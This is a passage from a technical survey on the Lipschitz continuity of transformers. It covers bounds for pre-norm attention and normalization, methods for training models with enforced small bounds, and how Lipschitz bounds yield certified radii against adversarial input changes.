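The next step is attention on the ball. Let V be the value matrix, and let A be the product of the query and key matrices, including the scaling factor, so that the score between two tokens is a product of their vectors with A in between. Suppose every token lies within the ball of radius R and moves by at most a very small δ. A token's output is a weighted average of values, and it changes for two reasons:

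- The values change by at most ‖V‖δ each, so their average changes by at most ‖V‖δ.
- The weights change. Each score changes by at most 2‖A‖Rδ, because both of its tokens move. Emadi proves that if no score changes by more than s, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most s. No value is longer than ‖V‖R, so the output changes by at most 2‖A‖‖V‖R²δ.

The local Lipschitz constant of attention is therefore at most ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) everywhere in the ball. Since the ball is convex, the supremum theorem implies that this is also a Lipschitz bound for the whole ball. With several heads, the bound is the sum of the bounds for each head, multiplied by the norm of the output matrix.

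The MLP's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its two weight matrices and the maximum slope of its nonlinearity. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives this slope as 1.1289 for GELU.

Let N be the bound for the normalization layers, S the bound for attention on the ball and M the bound for the MLP. Each layer has two residual connections, so the rules for sums and compositions give

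layer constant ≤ (1 + N·S)(1 + N·M),

which is Emadi's bound for a complete pre-norm layer. The bound for the whole model is the product over all layers, times the constants of the final normalization and the output matrix. The vectors that the residual connections carry can be as large as they like, because each block normalizes them before using them.

The proof assumes only that the weights are finite, so it also covers a randomly initialized model. Training affects the size of the Lipschitz constant but not whether it is finite.

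The bound also doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so the same constant holds for texts of any length. If distance is measured by the token that moves most, a pre-norm transformer therefore meets even Luo and colleagues' stricter standard, which doesn't let the constant depend on sequence length.

Causal masks and biases on the queries and keys, both common in real models, don't change the conclusion. A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, which only removes terms from the average. Castin and colleagues show that the key bias has no effect, because it shifts all of a token's scores equally, and that the query bias enlarges the bound but leaves it finite.

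### Where the proof fails

The proof needs epsilon to be above zero. Without it, RMSNorm sends a very short vector and its negative to opposite sides of the ball, even though the two are close together. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) likewise notes that LayerNorm is Lipschitz with epsilon but not without it. Luo and colleagues state that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz as σ approaches zero, which is correct only for the version without epsilon.

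Even with epsilon at zero, the layer is Lipschitz on any set of vectors whose σ never falls below some s > 0, with constant at most max|γ|/s. The main theorem of *ModHiFi* assumes a similar lower bound.

In a post-norm transformer, every attention layer except the first receives normalized vectors, while the first receives the raw embeddings. If these can be arbitrarily large, the model has no Lipschitz constant in general, and the normalization that follows doesn't prevent this. For the tokens 0, r and −r from the worked example in the previous section, with RMSNorm and ε = 10⁻⁵, the first token and its attention output are both zero, which is where RMSNorm is steepest. The slope of the first token's output is about 21,500 at r = 10 and 2.1 million at r = 100. A pre-norm block turns r into almost exactly 1 before attention, and its slope is about 317 at both values.

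In practice the embeddings come from a finite table, so they all lie in a ball, and the model is Lipschitz on that ball. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) use this argument for transformers without normalization in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, and state that the restriction to bounded inputs is not significant in practice because the input space is finite. Some post-norm models, including BERT, also normalize the embeddings before the first layer, which removes the exception.

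Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes made a similar remark earlier, in *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021). They prove that attention is Lipschitz if the token vectors lie in a bounded, closed and convex set and the exponentials of the scores stay above some positive number. They add, without argument, that a trained attention network satisfies both conditions automatically. This is right, because fixed weights and a finite set of possible texts produce only finitely many hidden vectors. In a pre-norm model, the normalization layers guarantee the conditions for arbitrary embeddings too.

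Their theorem treats a text as a distribution of points, so it also covers comparisons between texts of different lengths. They use this to suggest why some language models give the same answer, "dog", to "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". The word "not" changes the text only slightly, and a smooth model's output may not change enough in response. But this explanation requires a small Lipschitz constant, and their theorem shows only that the constant is finite.

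The MLP's nonlinearity can also break Lipschitz continuity. Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², has slope 2x for positive x, which grows without limit. Gated MLPs, which many recent language models use, have the same problem because they multiply two functions of the input. Normalizing the MLP's input avoids this, because normalized inputs lie in a ball, where both have bounded slopes. A transformer that feeds unnormalized vectors to such an MLP has no Lipschitz constant on the whole space, even if its attention layers have one.

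### Why the bound is so large

With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, 1/√ε is about 316. The bound includes this factor for every normalization layer, but the layer reaches it only if all entries of a token's vector are nearly equal:

| Standard deviation of the vector's entries | Local Lipschitz constant of LayerNorm (scales of 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 302 |
| 0 | 316 |

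Suppose a model has 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, and each attention block and MLP has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The bound for each layer is then (1 + 316)², or about 100,000, and the bound for all 12 layers is about 10⁶⁰. If the standard deviation never fell below 1 at any normalization layer, the bound for all 12 layers would be 4¹², or about 17 million.

Even the smaller figure is useless as a guarantee, and a bound of 1 for attention is optimistic. With learned scales of 1 and vectors of 768 entries, R² is 768, so attention's bound is 1,537 if ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1.

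The bound is large partly because the block really is steep. In the pre-norm example with the tokens 0, r and −r, the attention block and its residual connection have a slope of about 317 when the first token is at zero. The general bound for this block is 1 + 316 × 3, or about 950, so its true constant lies between 317 and 950. The slope is large because normalization is steep for a token at zero, and the other two tokens are far enough apart that the attention output changes with the first token.

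Like the product bound for convolutional networks, this bound assumes that all layers reach their worst case together, and the proof does not show that any input makes them do so. A model can therefore have a finite Lipschitz constant with an extremely large bound on it and still be fairly smooth on all the text it is ever given.

### Attention and the length of the text

Castin and colleagues bound a single attention head in ordinary Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared changes over all tokens. For n tokens in a ball of radius R, the Lipschitz constant is at most

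√3 · ‖V‖ · (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½.

This grows like √n. They also give a bound that does not depend on n, which follows from earlier work that treats a text as a distribution of points:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, the bound that depends on n is √(15n + 3), and the bound that doesn't is 4e², or about 29.6. The second is smaller when n is above about 58. The proof of the first bound gives n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1, and using n + 1 raises this threshold to about 145.

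The two bounds cross only at values of n far larger than real models reach. Castin and colleagues find that γR² is of the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. Here γ is computed from the eigenvalues of A and is at most ‖A‖. The bound that does not depend on n is then at least e²⁰⁰‖V‖, or about 10⁸⁷‖V‖.

The √n arises when all the other tokens attend mainly to one token. Moving that token by h then moves each of the other n − 1 outputs by about h, for a total Euclidean change of about h√(n − 1). Castin and colleagues construct such an input and prove that, with V the identity matrix, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 when n is at most 1 + exp(2R²γ). With R²γ around 100, every realistic text is short enough.

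The bound grows with n at the right rate, but it may be too large. With R²γ = 100 and V the identity, it is at least about 700 times the lower bound. The factor R² occurs without the growth in n for inputs such as 0, R and −R. Castin and colleagues find inputs that have both the factor and the growth, but these need about exp(2γR²) tokens.

They also prove that such steep inputs are rare when tokens are large. For almost every arrangement of token vectors, as all the vectors are scaled up together, the steepness stops depending on R and is at most about ‖V‖√n in the limit. Each token then puts nearly all its attention weight on a single token, possibly itself, so small changes to the input hardly affect the weights.

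Emadi argues that the √n comes from the choice of distance. If the distance between two texts is instead that between the corresponding tokens that differ most, the input in which every token attends to the same one no longer produces a √n, because no output moves further than that token did. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, the bound in this distance is 3 for a text of any length. Both distances are valid, the Euclidean one when an attacker's total change to the text is limited, and Emadi's when the change to each token is limited.

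### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues tested whether this growth occurs on real text. They used BERT, which is pretrained to fill in missing words, both in its usual form and with a causal mask. They also used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, both pretrained and with random weights. Each model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768-dimensional vectors. The texts came from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran the model on 10 non-overlapping passages and recorded the input vectors of a chosen attention layer.

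They then computed the local Lipschitz constant of that layer at each recorded input. For 100 tokens the Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix, so they used the power method.

The local constant grew roughly like n^¼ for both versions of BERT and for GPT-2 with random weights, so going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies it by about 2.7. Growth like √n would multiply it by about 7.1. The trend didn't depend on the dataset, layer depth or mask.

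They also built inputs to make the layers as steep as possible. Gradient ascent worked poorly, so they used the construction from their theory, which puts one token at one point and all the others at another. On these inputs the constant grew like √n. For BERT, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text, 15.5 for the usual form and 21.5 for the masked one.

For GPT-2 with random weights, √n growth required vectors of length 100, although real text produced vectors of length 27.7. Shorter vectors gave slower growth. This case therefore confirms the theory of attention but does not show that the model can reach √n, since its normalization layers would not produce vectors that long.

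In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant sometimes grew faster than √n on real text, which seems to contradict the theorem. Castin and colleagues trace this to the learned position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its embeddings, which make the norms of the vectors entering attention depend on the length of the text. LayerNorm doesn't prevent this, because its learned scales and shifts allow outputs with different norms. The bound assumes a fixed R, and it still holds if R is set to the largest norm that occurs.

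These measurements cover single attention layers, not whole models, and texts of at most 100 tokens. They are also lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, since each is the slope at one input.

### The constant of softmax

Every bound on the Lipschitz constant of attention depends on the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Most earlier work took the softmax constant to be 1, and one paper gave 1/4. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that it is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm.

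If the outputs of softmax are s₁, …, s_n, the absolute values in row i of its Jacobian add up to 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 when s_i is 1/2. The largest row sum is the Jacobian's induced ∞-norm, and the largest column sum is its induced 1-norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so these two norms are equal, and a standard inequality bounds the induced p-norm by 1/2 for every p in between. With more than two inputs, the induced Euclidean norm stays below 1/2 but approaches it as two of the outputs approach 1/2 and the rest approach zero.

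Nair also added small random amounts to the attention scores inside real models and measured how much the attention weights changed. The largest ratio of weight change to score change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for the more recent Qwen3-8B, so softmax comes very close to its worst case on ordinary text.

The constant of 1 in the proof for pre-norm transformers doesn't contradict this, because it relates the largest change in any score to the total change in the weights. If two tokens have equal scores and one score rises by a small amount h while the other falls by h, each weight changes by about h/2. That is half the largest change in a score, but the sizes of the two weight changes add up to about h.

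### Bounds that use the attention weights

A bound over a ball has to allow for the worst attention weights that any input in the ball could produce. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, instead bound the local Lipschitz constant at one input X, where the weights are known. Their bound for one head is

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max_i ‖J_i‖),

where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of token vectors, and J_i is the Jacobian of softmax at token i's scores. They show that the norm of J_i is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the token's two largest weights. This is 0.5 if a token divides its attention equally between two others, 0.02 if it puts 99% on one and 1% on another, and 0.01 if it spreads its attention evenly over 100.

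For the tokens 0, r and −r, with r = 10 and ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the local constant is about 67. Yudin and colleagues' bound is about 134, while Castin and colleagues' bound for the ball is about 625. When the first token moves from 0 to 1, almost all of its attention goes to the token at 10. The local constant then falls to about 1.4, and Yudin and colleagues' bound falls to about 1.5.

In a large vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues' formula overestimated the norm of J_i by 3.5% on average, while a simpler one that uses only the largest weight overestimated it by 85%. In theory their bound on attention can grow faster with n than Castin and colleagues' bound, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, but Yudin and colleagues report that theirs was tighter in the vision models they tested.

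Like any local Lipschitz constant, the bound holds only at the input where it is computed, and the example shows how much it can change when one token moves by 1. A guarantee over a ball would still require bounding the attention weights for all inputs in the ball.

Training tends to concentrate attention on fewer tokens, which could make it less sensitive. Emadi tested this on three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters early in training. He measured sensitivity as the total weight that can move when no attention score changes by more than a given amount. This total is greatest when some group of tokens holds exactly half the weight, however unevenly the weight is spread within the group. For example, attention with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 is as sensitive as attention with four equal weights.

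During training, the average of each token's largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. But the median token's sensitivity stayed near its maximum in every layer Emadi sampled. Sensitivity fell clearly only for the minority of tokens whose attention went almost entirely to one position.

His result and that of Yudin and colleagues differ partly because they measure distance differently. When attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, softmax has a local Lipschitz constant of 0.01 in Euclidean distance but 1, the maximum, in Emadi's measure. If half of the scores rise by h and half fall by h, each weight moves by only h/100, but the 100 changes add up to h. Any claim that training makes attention more or less smooth therefore has to be stated for a particular distance.

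### The two claims

Recent papers disagree about whether transformers are Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues list attention and LayerNorm as not Lipschitz and describe designs that replace both. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) checks the parts of a transformer one by one and concludes that its hidden layers are Lipschitz, given a bound on the size of attention's inputs. *LAWS* (2026) states a Lipschitz bound for a complete pre-norm transformer with epsilon above zero.

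A dot-product attention layer is not Lipschitz continuous on unbounded inputs, and in general neither is a transformer that feeds unbounded vectors to such a layer. Meyer and colleagues say that a transformer is not globally Lipschitz because attention isn't. This is a fair conclusion for the model they study, which has no normalization, but it is false for pre-norm transformers with a normalization epsilon above zero.

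These models are Lipschitz whether or not they are well trained. Training can change how close the vectors inside the model come to the region where normalization is steep. If they stay well away from it on the inputs of interest, the factor of 316 per normalization layer can fall to 1 or less, which is a much stronger property than having a finite Lipschitz constant. Whether the vectors stay that far away has to be measured for each model.

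## Can a transformer be trained to have a small Lipschitz constant?

The proof that pre-norm transformers are Lipschitz continuous gives bounds as large as 10⁶⁰, which are useless as guarantees. Several groups have therefore changed the design and training of transformers so that they can prove a much smaller bound. This worked for small models, but in the largest test so far, on a language model with 145 million parameters, enforcing a small bound reduced accuracy by almost half.

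### Why depth is the main difficulty

A transformer with 12 layers has 24 residual connections, two per layer. If each connection adds the output of a block with a Lipschitz bound of 10 to the block's input, the bound for each sum is 1 + 10, and the bound for the network is 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵. Reducing each block's constant to 1 is not enough by itself, since the bound for the network would still be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

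The usual remedy is to replace the sum with a weighted average, also called a convex residual connection. With N residual connections in the network, each one computes

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x).

If the block has a bound of K, the connection has a bound of 1 + (K − 1)/N. The N connections together have a bound of at most e^(K−1), however large N is. For 24 connections around blocks with a bound of 10, this lowers the network's bound from 10²⁵ to about 2,100. If every block has a bound of 1, the network also has a bound of 1.

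This works only if K stays the same as the network gets deeper. That is hard to arrange because the bound for an attention layer depends on the size of the layer's input vectors.

### LipsFormer

Kim and colleagues had already replaced dot-product attention with a Lipschitz continuous version based on distance. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, also replaced other parts of a vision transformer and bounded the constant of the whole network at the start of training. They wanted more stable training, not robustness guarantees, and made four changes:

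- CenterNorm replaces LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, so it has no steep region. Its constant is almost exactly 1 until training changes its learned scales.
- Cosine attention rescales every query, key and value to a length of about 1, with a small epsilon in the denominator.
- Each residual connection computes x + αf(x), where α is learned and starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2.
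- Before training, they divide the weight matrices of the MLPs and convolutions by their spectral norms, so that each starts with a constant of 1.

They prove that if α is 1 divided by the number of blocks, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most exp(κ), where κ is the largest constant of any block. This bound doesn't depend on depth, but it grows exponentially with κ. It is about 2.7 for κ = 1, about 22,000 for κ = 10 and about 10⁴³⁴ for κ = 1,000. Their bound for cosine attention grows with the square of the number of tokens and with 1/√epsilon. For 100 tokens, an epsilon of one millionth and all other factors equal to 1, it is about 20 million.

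The theorem also covers only the untrained network. During training, nothing limits the weights, α or the learned scales. Qi and colleagues note that keeping these scales within a fixed range would be easy, but they left them free. Training raises the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks many times over, so a bound at initialization is weak evidence that the trained model's constant is small.

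The changes did make training more stable. The smallest LipsFormer needed no warmup, the usual period of small training steps at the start, and reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.7% for CSwin, the design it was based on. Training did not converge when Qi and colleagues put LayerNorm back, and it diverged with dot-product attention or a starting α of 0.4.

It is less clear whether Lipschitz continuity explains the gain in accuracy. In shorter runs, initializing with standard random weights gave the same accuracy (81.6%) as initializing with weights divided by their spectral norms. The convolutions that Qi and colleagues added to each block raised accuracy by 0.9 points in those runs, about as much as LipsFormer's whole lead over CSwin.

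### Limiting the weights throughout training

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) limits the norm of every weight matrix after every training step and compares several ways of doing so. If a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 and the limit is 2, spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix, which gives 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Capping lowers only the value above the limit, which gives 2, 1 and 0.5 and preserves more of what the matrix has learned.

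Capping singular values exactly requires a singular value decomposition, which is slow on graphics processors. Their method, spectral soft cap, approximates the cap with matrix multiplications. It replaces W with W − αWWᵀW, then applies the same formula, with a plus sign, to the result. The product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W but cubed singular values, so large values shrink much more than small ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.2 hardly changes, 1 becomes 0.97 and 2 becomes 1.37.

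The method is designed for Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. The spectral norm of an update is then at most the learning rate. Newhouse and colleagues prove that there is always an α just strong enough to cancel the growth an update can cause, so a matrix that starts within the limit stays within it. They have no such proof for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, because it doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates.

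With Muon, ordinary weight decay also strictly limits the norm of a weight matrix. If a step with learning rate η adds at most η to the norm and weight decay removes a fraction λη of it, the two effects balance at a norm of 1/λ.

In 2,400 training runs (1,600 of small image classifiers and 800 of small transformers), Muon reached both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Of the methods for limiting weights, only spectral normalization and two versions of capping came within one percentage point of plain weight decay's accuracy on images.

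### How they bound a transformer

Newhouse and colleagues, like Emadi, measure the distance between two texts as the largest change in any token's vector. They measure the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. They use weighted averages for the residual connections, remove the normalization layers, and divide GELU by its maximum slope so that its Lipschitz constant is 1.

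They also divide each query-key dot product by d, the number of entries in a query, instead of the standard √d. Dividing by √d suits queries and keys that point in random directions, but training can align them. If both have an RMS of 1 and point the same way, their dot product is d, so the standard score is √d. Dividing by d keeps every score between −1 and 1.

With this scaling, Newhouse and colleagues prove that attention, as a function of its queries, keys and values, has a Lipschitz bound of

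max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where each norm is the RMS of the largest vector of its kind. If none exceeds 1, the bound is 1. A change in one token affects its query, key and value at once, so they also divide attention's output by 3.

The scaling limits how much attention the model can concentrate on one token. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the attention weight of another, so a single token among 1,000 can receive at most about 0.7% of the weight. Larger weight norms allow larger scores, but they also raise the Lipschitz bound.

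Without normalization layers, nothing resets the size of the vectors between blocks. The calculation of the network's bound therefore has two steps:

1. Start with embeddings whose RMS is at most 1, and use the weight norms to work out how large the vectors could become after each block.
2. Insert these sizes into the bound for attention, multiply the weight norms to bound each MLP, and combine the results with the rule for weighted averages.

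### Results on small models

Newhouse and colleagues trained two small fully connected classifiers on CIFAR-10 to the same accuracy, about 45%, where guessing would give 10%. The one trained with Muon and spectral soft cap has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay has a bound of 7,618.8. Both bounds are for RMS distance between images and between scores. In Euclidean distance, the bounds are smaller, about 0.87 and 435, because an image has 3,072 numbers and the output has only 10.

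They then attacked 2,000 test images with changes of increasing Euclidean length. The constrained network stayed more accurate under larger attacks. Its average probability for the correct class was lower on unaltered images but fell slowly as the attacks grew, while the other network's started higher and fell abruptly.

One would expect this if the constrained network is smoother. But the networks were also trained with different optimizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight limit. And the attacks don't prove anything about changes they didn't find.

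A small three-layer transformer, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model with twice as many layers, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the older model may not be well tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

Dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz bound always lowers the bound to 1. The top answer stays the same, but the probabilities become nearly equal if the original bound was large. Newhouse and colleagues did not do this, and their low loss shows that their model's probabilities are still informative, since nearly equal ones would give a high loss.

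### A language model with 145 million parameters

The larger test used internet text and the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to about GPT-2's quality as fast as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the network's largest activation (the largest number computed inside it) in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
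|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | ∞ | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | only at the start | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained, spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained, spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained, spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Constrained, spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

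The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss is 5.05, against 3.28 for the baseline, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.6% instead of 3.8%. The model that matched the baseline had weight norms of up to 16 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, and it was trained on four times as much text.

The weight limits did replace the usual stabilizers. The constrained models trained stably without normalization layers, while the same design without weight limits diverged.

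The bounds need two small corrections. First, the published formula for the MLP divides by the slope of GELU a second time, although the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by about 6% and the bound of 10²⁶⁴ by a factor of at most 4.3. Second, for LipsFormer, Newhouse and colleagues set the number of tokens in the attention formula to 128, the width of an attention head. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula would give about 10¹⁵¹ instead of 10¹³⁰. They also had to choose an epsilon of one millionth for LipsFormer, because the official code sets it to zero, and there may be no finite bound in that case.

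### What the infinity and the 10²⁶⁴ mean

Newhouse and colleagues call the baseline "non-Lipschitz" and list its bound as infinite because their method has no rule for normalization layers and so can't compute a bound. The baseline normalizes the input of each block, so the proof for pre-norm transformers gives it a finite Lipschitz constant if the normalization's epsilon is above zero. The table therefore doesn't show that the baseline is less smooth than the constrained model that matches it.

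The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is also a calculated upper limit, not a measured value. Most of its orders of magnitude come from the first step of the calculation, which bounds the size of the vectors. If every weight norm is at the limit of 16, the formulas allow the vectors to grow by a factor of about 47 in each layer, reaching an RMS of about 10²⁰ after 12 layers. Attention's bound grows with the square of its inputs' size. With these weight norms, the formulas give a total bound of about 10²⁷⁴, and the growth of the vectors accounts for about 220 of the 274 orders of magnitude.

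On real text the largest activation was 160, so the vectors are far smaller than these sizes. Even if every vector had an RMS of 160 or less, the same formulas would still give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶. The rest of the looseness comes from multiplying the worst cases of all the blocks, as in any product bound. Tighter bounds for single parts would hardly help, since halving the bound of all 12 attention layers would divide the total by only 4,096.

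The figures of 160 and 148,480 measure the size of the activations, which doesn't determine how sharply they respond to the input. In the table, the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10¹¹⁰ has larger activations than the one with a bound of 10¹³⁴. Comparing how sharply the models respond would require measuring Jacobian norms or testing the models on pairs of similar texts. Small activations may still be useful, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest that they could allow training with lower-precision numbers.

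### What a 1-Lipschitz transformer could represent

The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 could mean that smooth transformers are too limited for language, or only that this way of enforcing the bound is too strict. A network can be smooth overall even if some of its layers are not, for example if one layer shrinks what another stretches. Limiting every matrix to a norm of 1 excludes such networks.

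Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study a design that controls the constant without weighted averages. Its MLP block computes

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

which is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. The Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖². If τ is at most 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The general rule for sums would give only 1 + τ‖W‖², which can be as large as 3.

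Their attention block is a gradient step too. For a token x and context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, it computes

x − η Σ_j p_j Ay_j,

where p_j is the softmax of the scores x · Ay_j. The matrix A serves for both the scores and the values, which a standard transformer keeps separate. The derivative with respect to x is the identity minus η times the covariance of the vectors Ay_j, weighted by attention. The same kind of covariance makes ordinary dot-product attention arbitrarily steep. Here the block subtracts it, and if η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖², the result again has eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

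A stack of these blocks is 1-Lipschitz in x at any depth if the context is fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite, and it may depend on the depth and the set of allowed tokens. In a language model, every token is part of the context for others, so the bound of 1 does not apply to changes to the text as a whole.

Their approximation theorem covers functions with one output on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Networks built from these blocks can approximate any such function as closely as desired, for any number of tokens, if the function is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a Lipschitz constant of at most C in the context. Constraining transformers to be smooth in this way therefore doesn't inherently prevent them from approximating smooth functions.

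The theorem does not guarantee that training would find a good approximation, or that the network would be of a practical size. It also allows linear maps of any size before and after the blocks, and covers only those networks whose overall function obeys both limits, which a training method would still have to enforce. A 1-Lipschitz function may not predict text well enough, in which case approximating one closely would not help.

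### Larger models since 2025

Since mid-2025, researchers have constrained parts of much larger transformers, usually to stabilize training. Newhouse and colleagues mention MuonClip, which limits the query and key weights to keep attention scores from growing too large. Moonshot AI used it to train a trillion-parameter model. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) constrains weight matrices in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and in a 200-layer network. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) shows that clipping the singular values of weight updates amounts to training under a limit on the weights' spectral norms, and tests models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

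Limiting weight norms doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz bound for the network. In Newhouse and colleagues' experiments, limiting the norm of every weight matrix to 8 still gave bounds above 10¹⁰⁰.

*mHC* (2025) controls the residual connections instead. It extends a design that replaces a transformer's single stream of vectors with several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. *mHC* makes the entries of this matrix non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to 1. The matrix then has a spectral norm of at most 1, and so does any product of such matrices, so mixing can't enlarge the difference between the streams for two inputs, however deep the network is. According to *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses this design. But the blocks still add their own outputs to the streams, so a block with a Lipschitz bound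 of 10 can raise the bound of its layer to 11.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification, and leave open whether training needs the Lipschitz property. The speedrun baseline trains stably with normalization layers and no limit on its weights, which suggests that training does not need a small provable bound.

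## What guarantee against adversarial inputs does a Lipschitz bound give?

A Lipschitz bound on a classifier guarantees a distance around each input within which no change to that input can alter the predicted class. The best image classifiers built for this purpose are both correct and provably stable against very small changes on about 41% of ImageNet photographs. Such guarantees have been much less useful for transformers, mainly because their provable Lipschitz bounds are so large.

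### The margin certificate

Suppose the class scores are L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance and an attacker adds a change δ to the input. The vector of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, the attacker has to close the margin M between the highest score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts. If the whole vector moves by L‖δ‖, each of the two scores can move by L‖δ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

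‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that a perturbation δ cannot change the predicted class if ‖δ‖ < margin/(√2 L), where the margin is the gap between the top two scores and L is the network's Lipschitz bound. The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, it is about 0.141. If distances are measured in the maximum norm, the factor √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then change by the full L‖δ‖.

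Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses a bound over a ball around each input, which can give a larger radius than a global bound but needs a new calculation for every input. A global bound needs only one calculation, after which each certificate takes a single run of the network to compute the margin.

L can be any proven upper bound, but a loose one makes the certified radius much smaller than it could be. Scaman and Virmaux's product bound for AlexNet is 36.2 million, so a margin of 2 gives a radius of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255, or 0.004, apart, so the certificate covers no 8-bit image except the original. With the bound of 10⁶⁰ for a 12-layer pre-norm transformer, the same margin gives a radius of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

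The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound. Dividing all the scores by L lowers the bound to 1 but also divides the margin by L, so the radius stays the same. A large margin by itself is no evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gave a certified radius of 0.24.

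The certificate improves if the last layer is treated separately. Let K be a Lipschitz bound for the network up to that layer, and let w_y and w_j be the weights that produce the scores of the predicted class y and another class j. The difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz bound of K · ‖w_y − w_j‖. For example, if w_y = (3, 1) and w_j = (3, −1), the difference between the weights has length 2, while √2 times the spectral norm of the whole layer is 6. The certified radius is three times as large with the separate treatment, because changes that raise both scores equally no longer count.

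### Certified accuracy

The certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires correct classification because a certificate only proves that the prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can also be stable.

Accuracy against attacks is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a search for harmful changes within distance r. It is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search may break more inputs, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) reports both for a small convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network classified 97.0% of unaltered test images correctly. Within a distance of 1.58, its accuracy was 68.9% against an attack and its certified accuracy was 50.1%,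 so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

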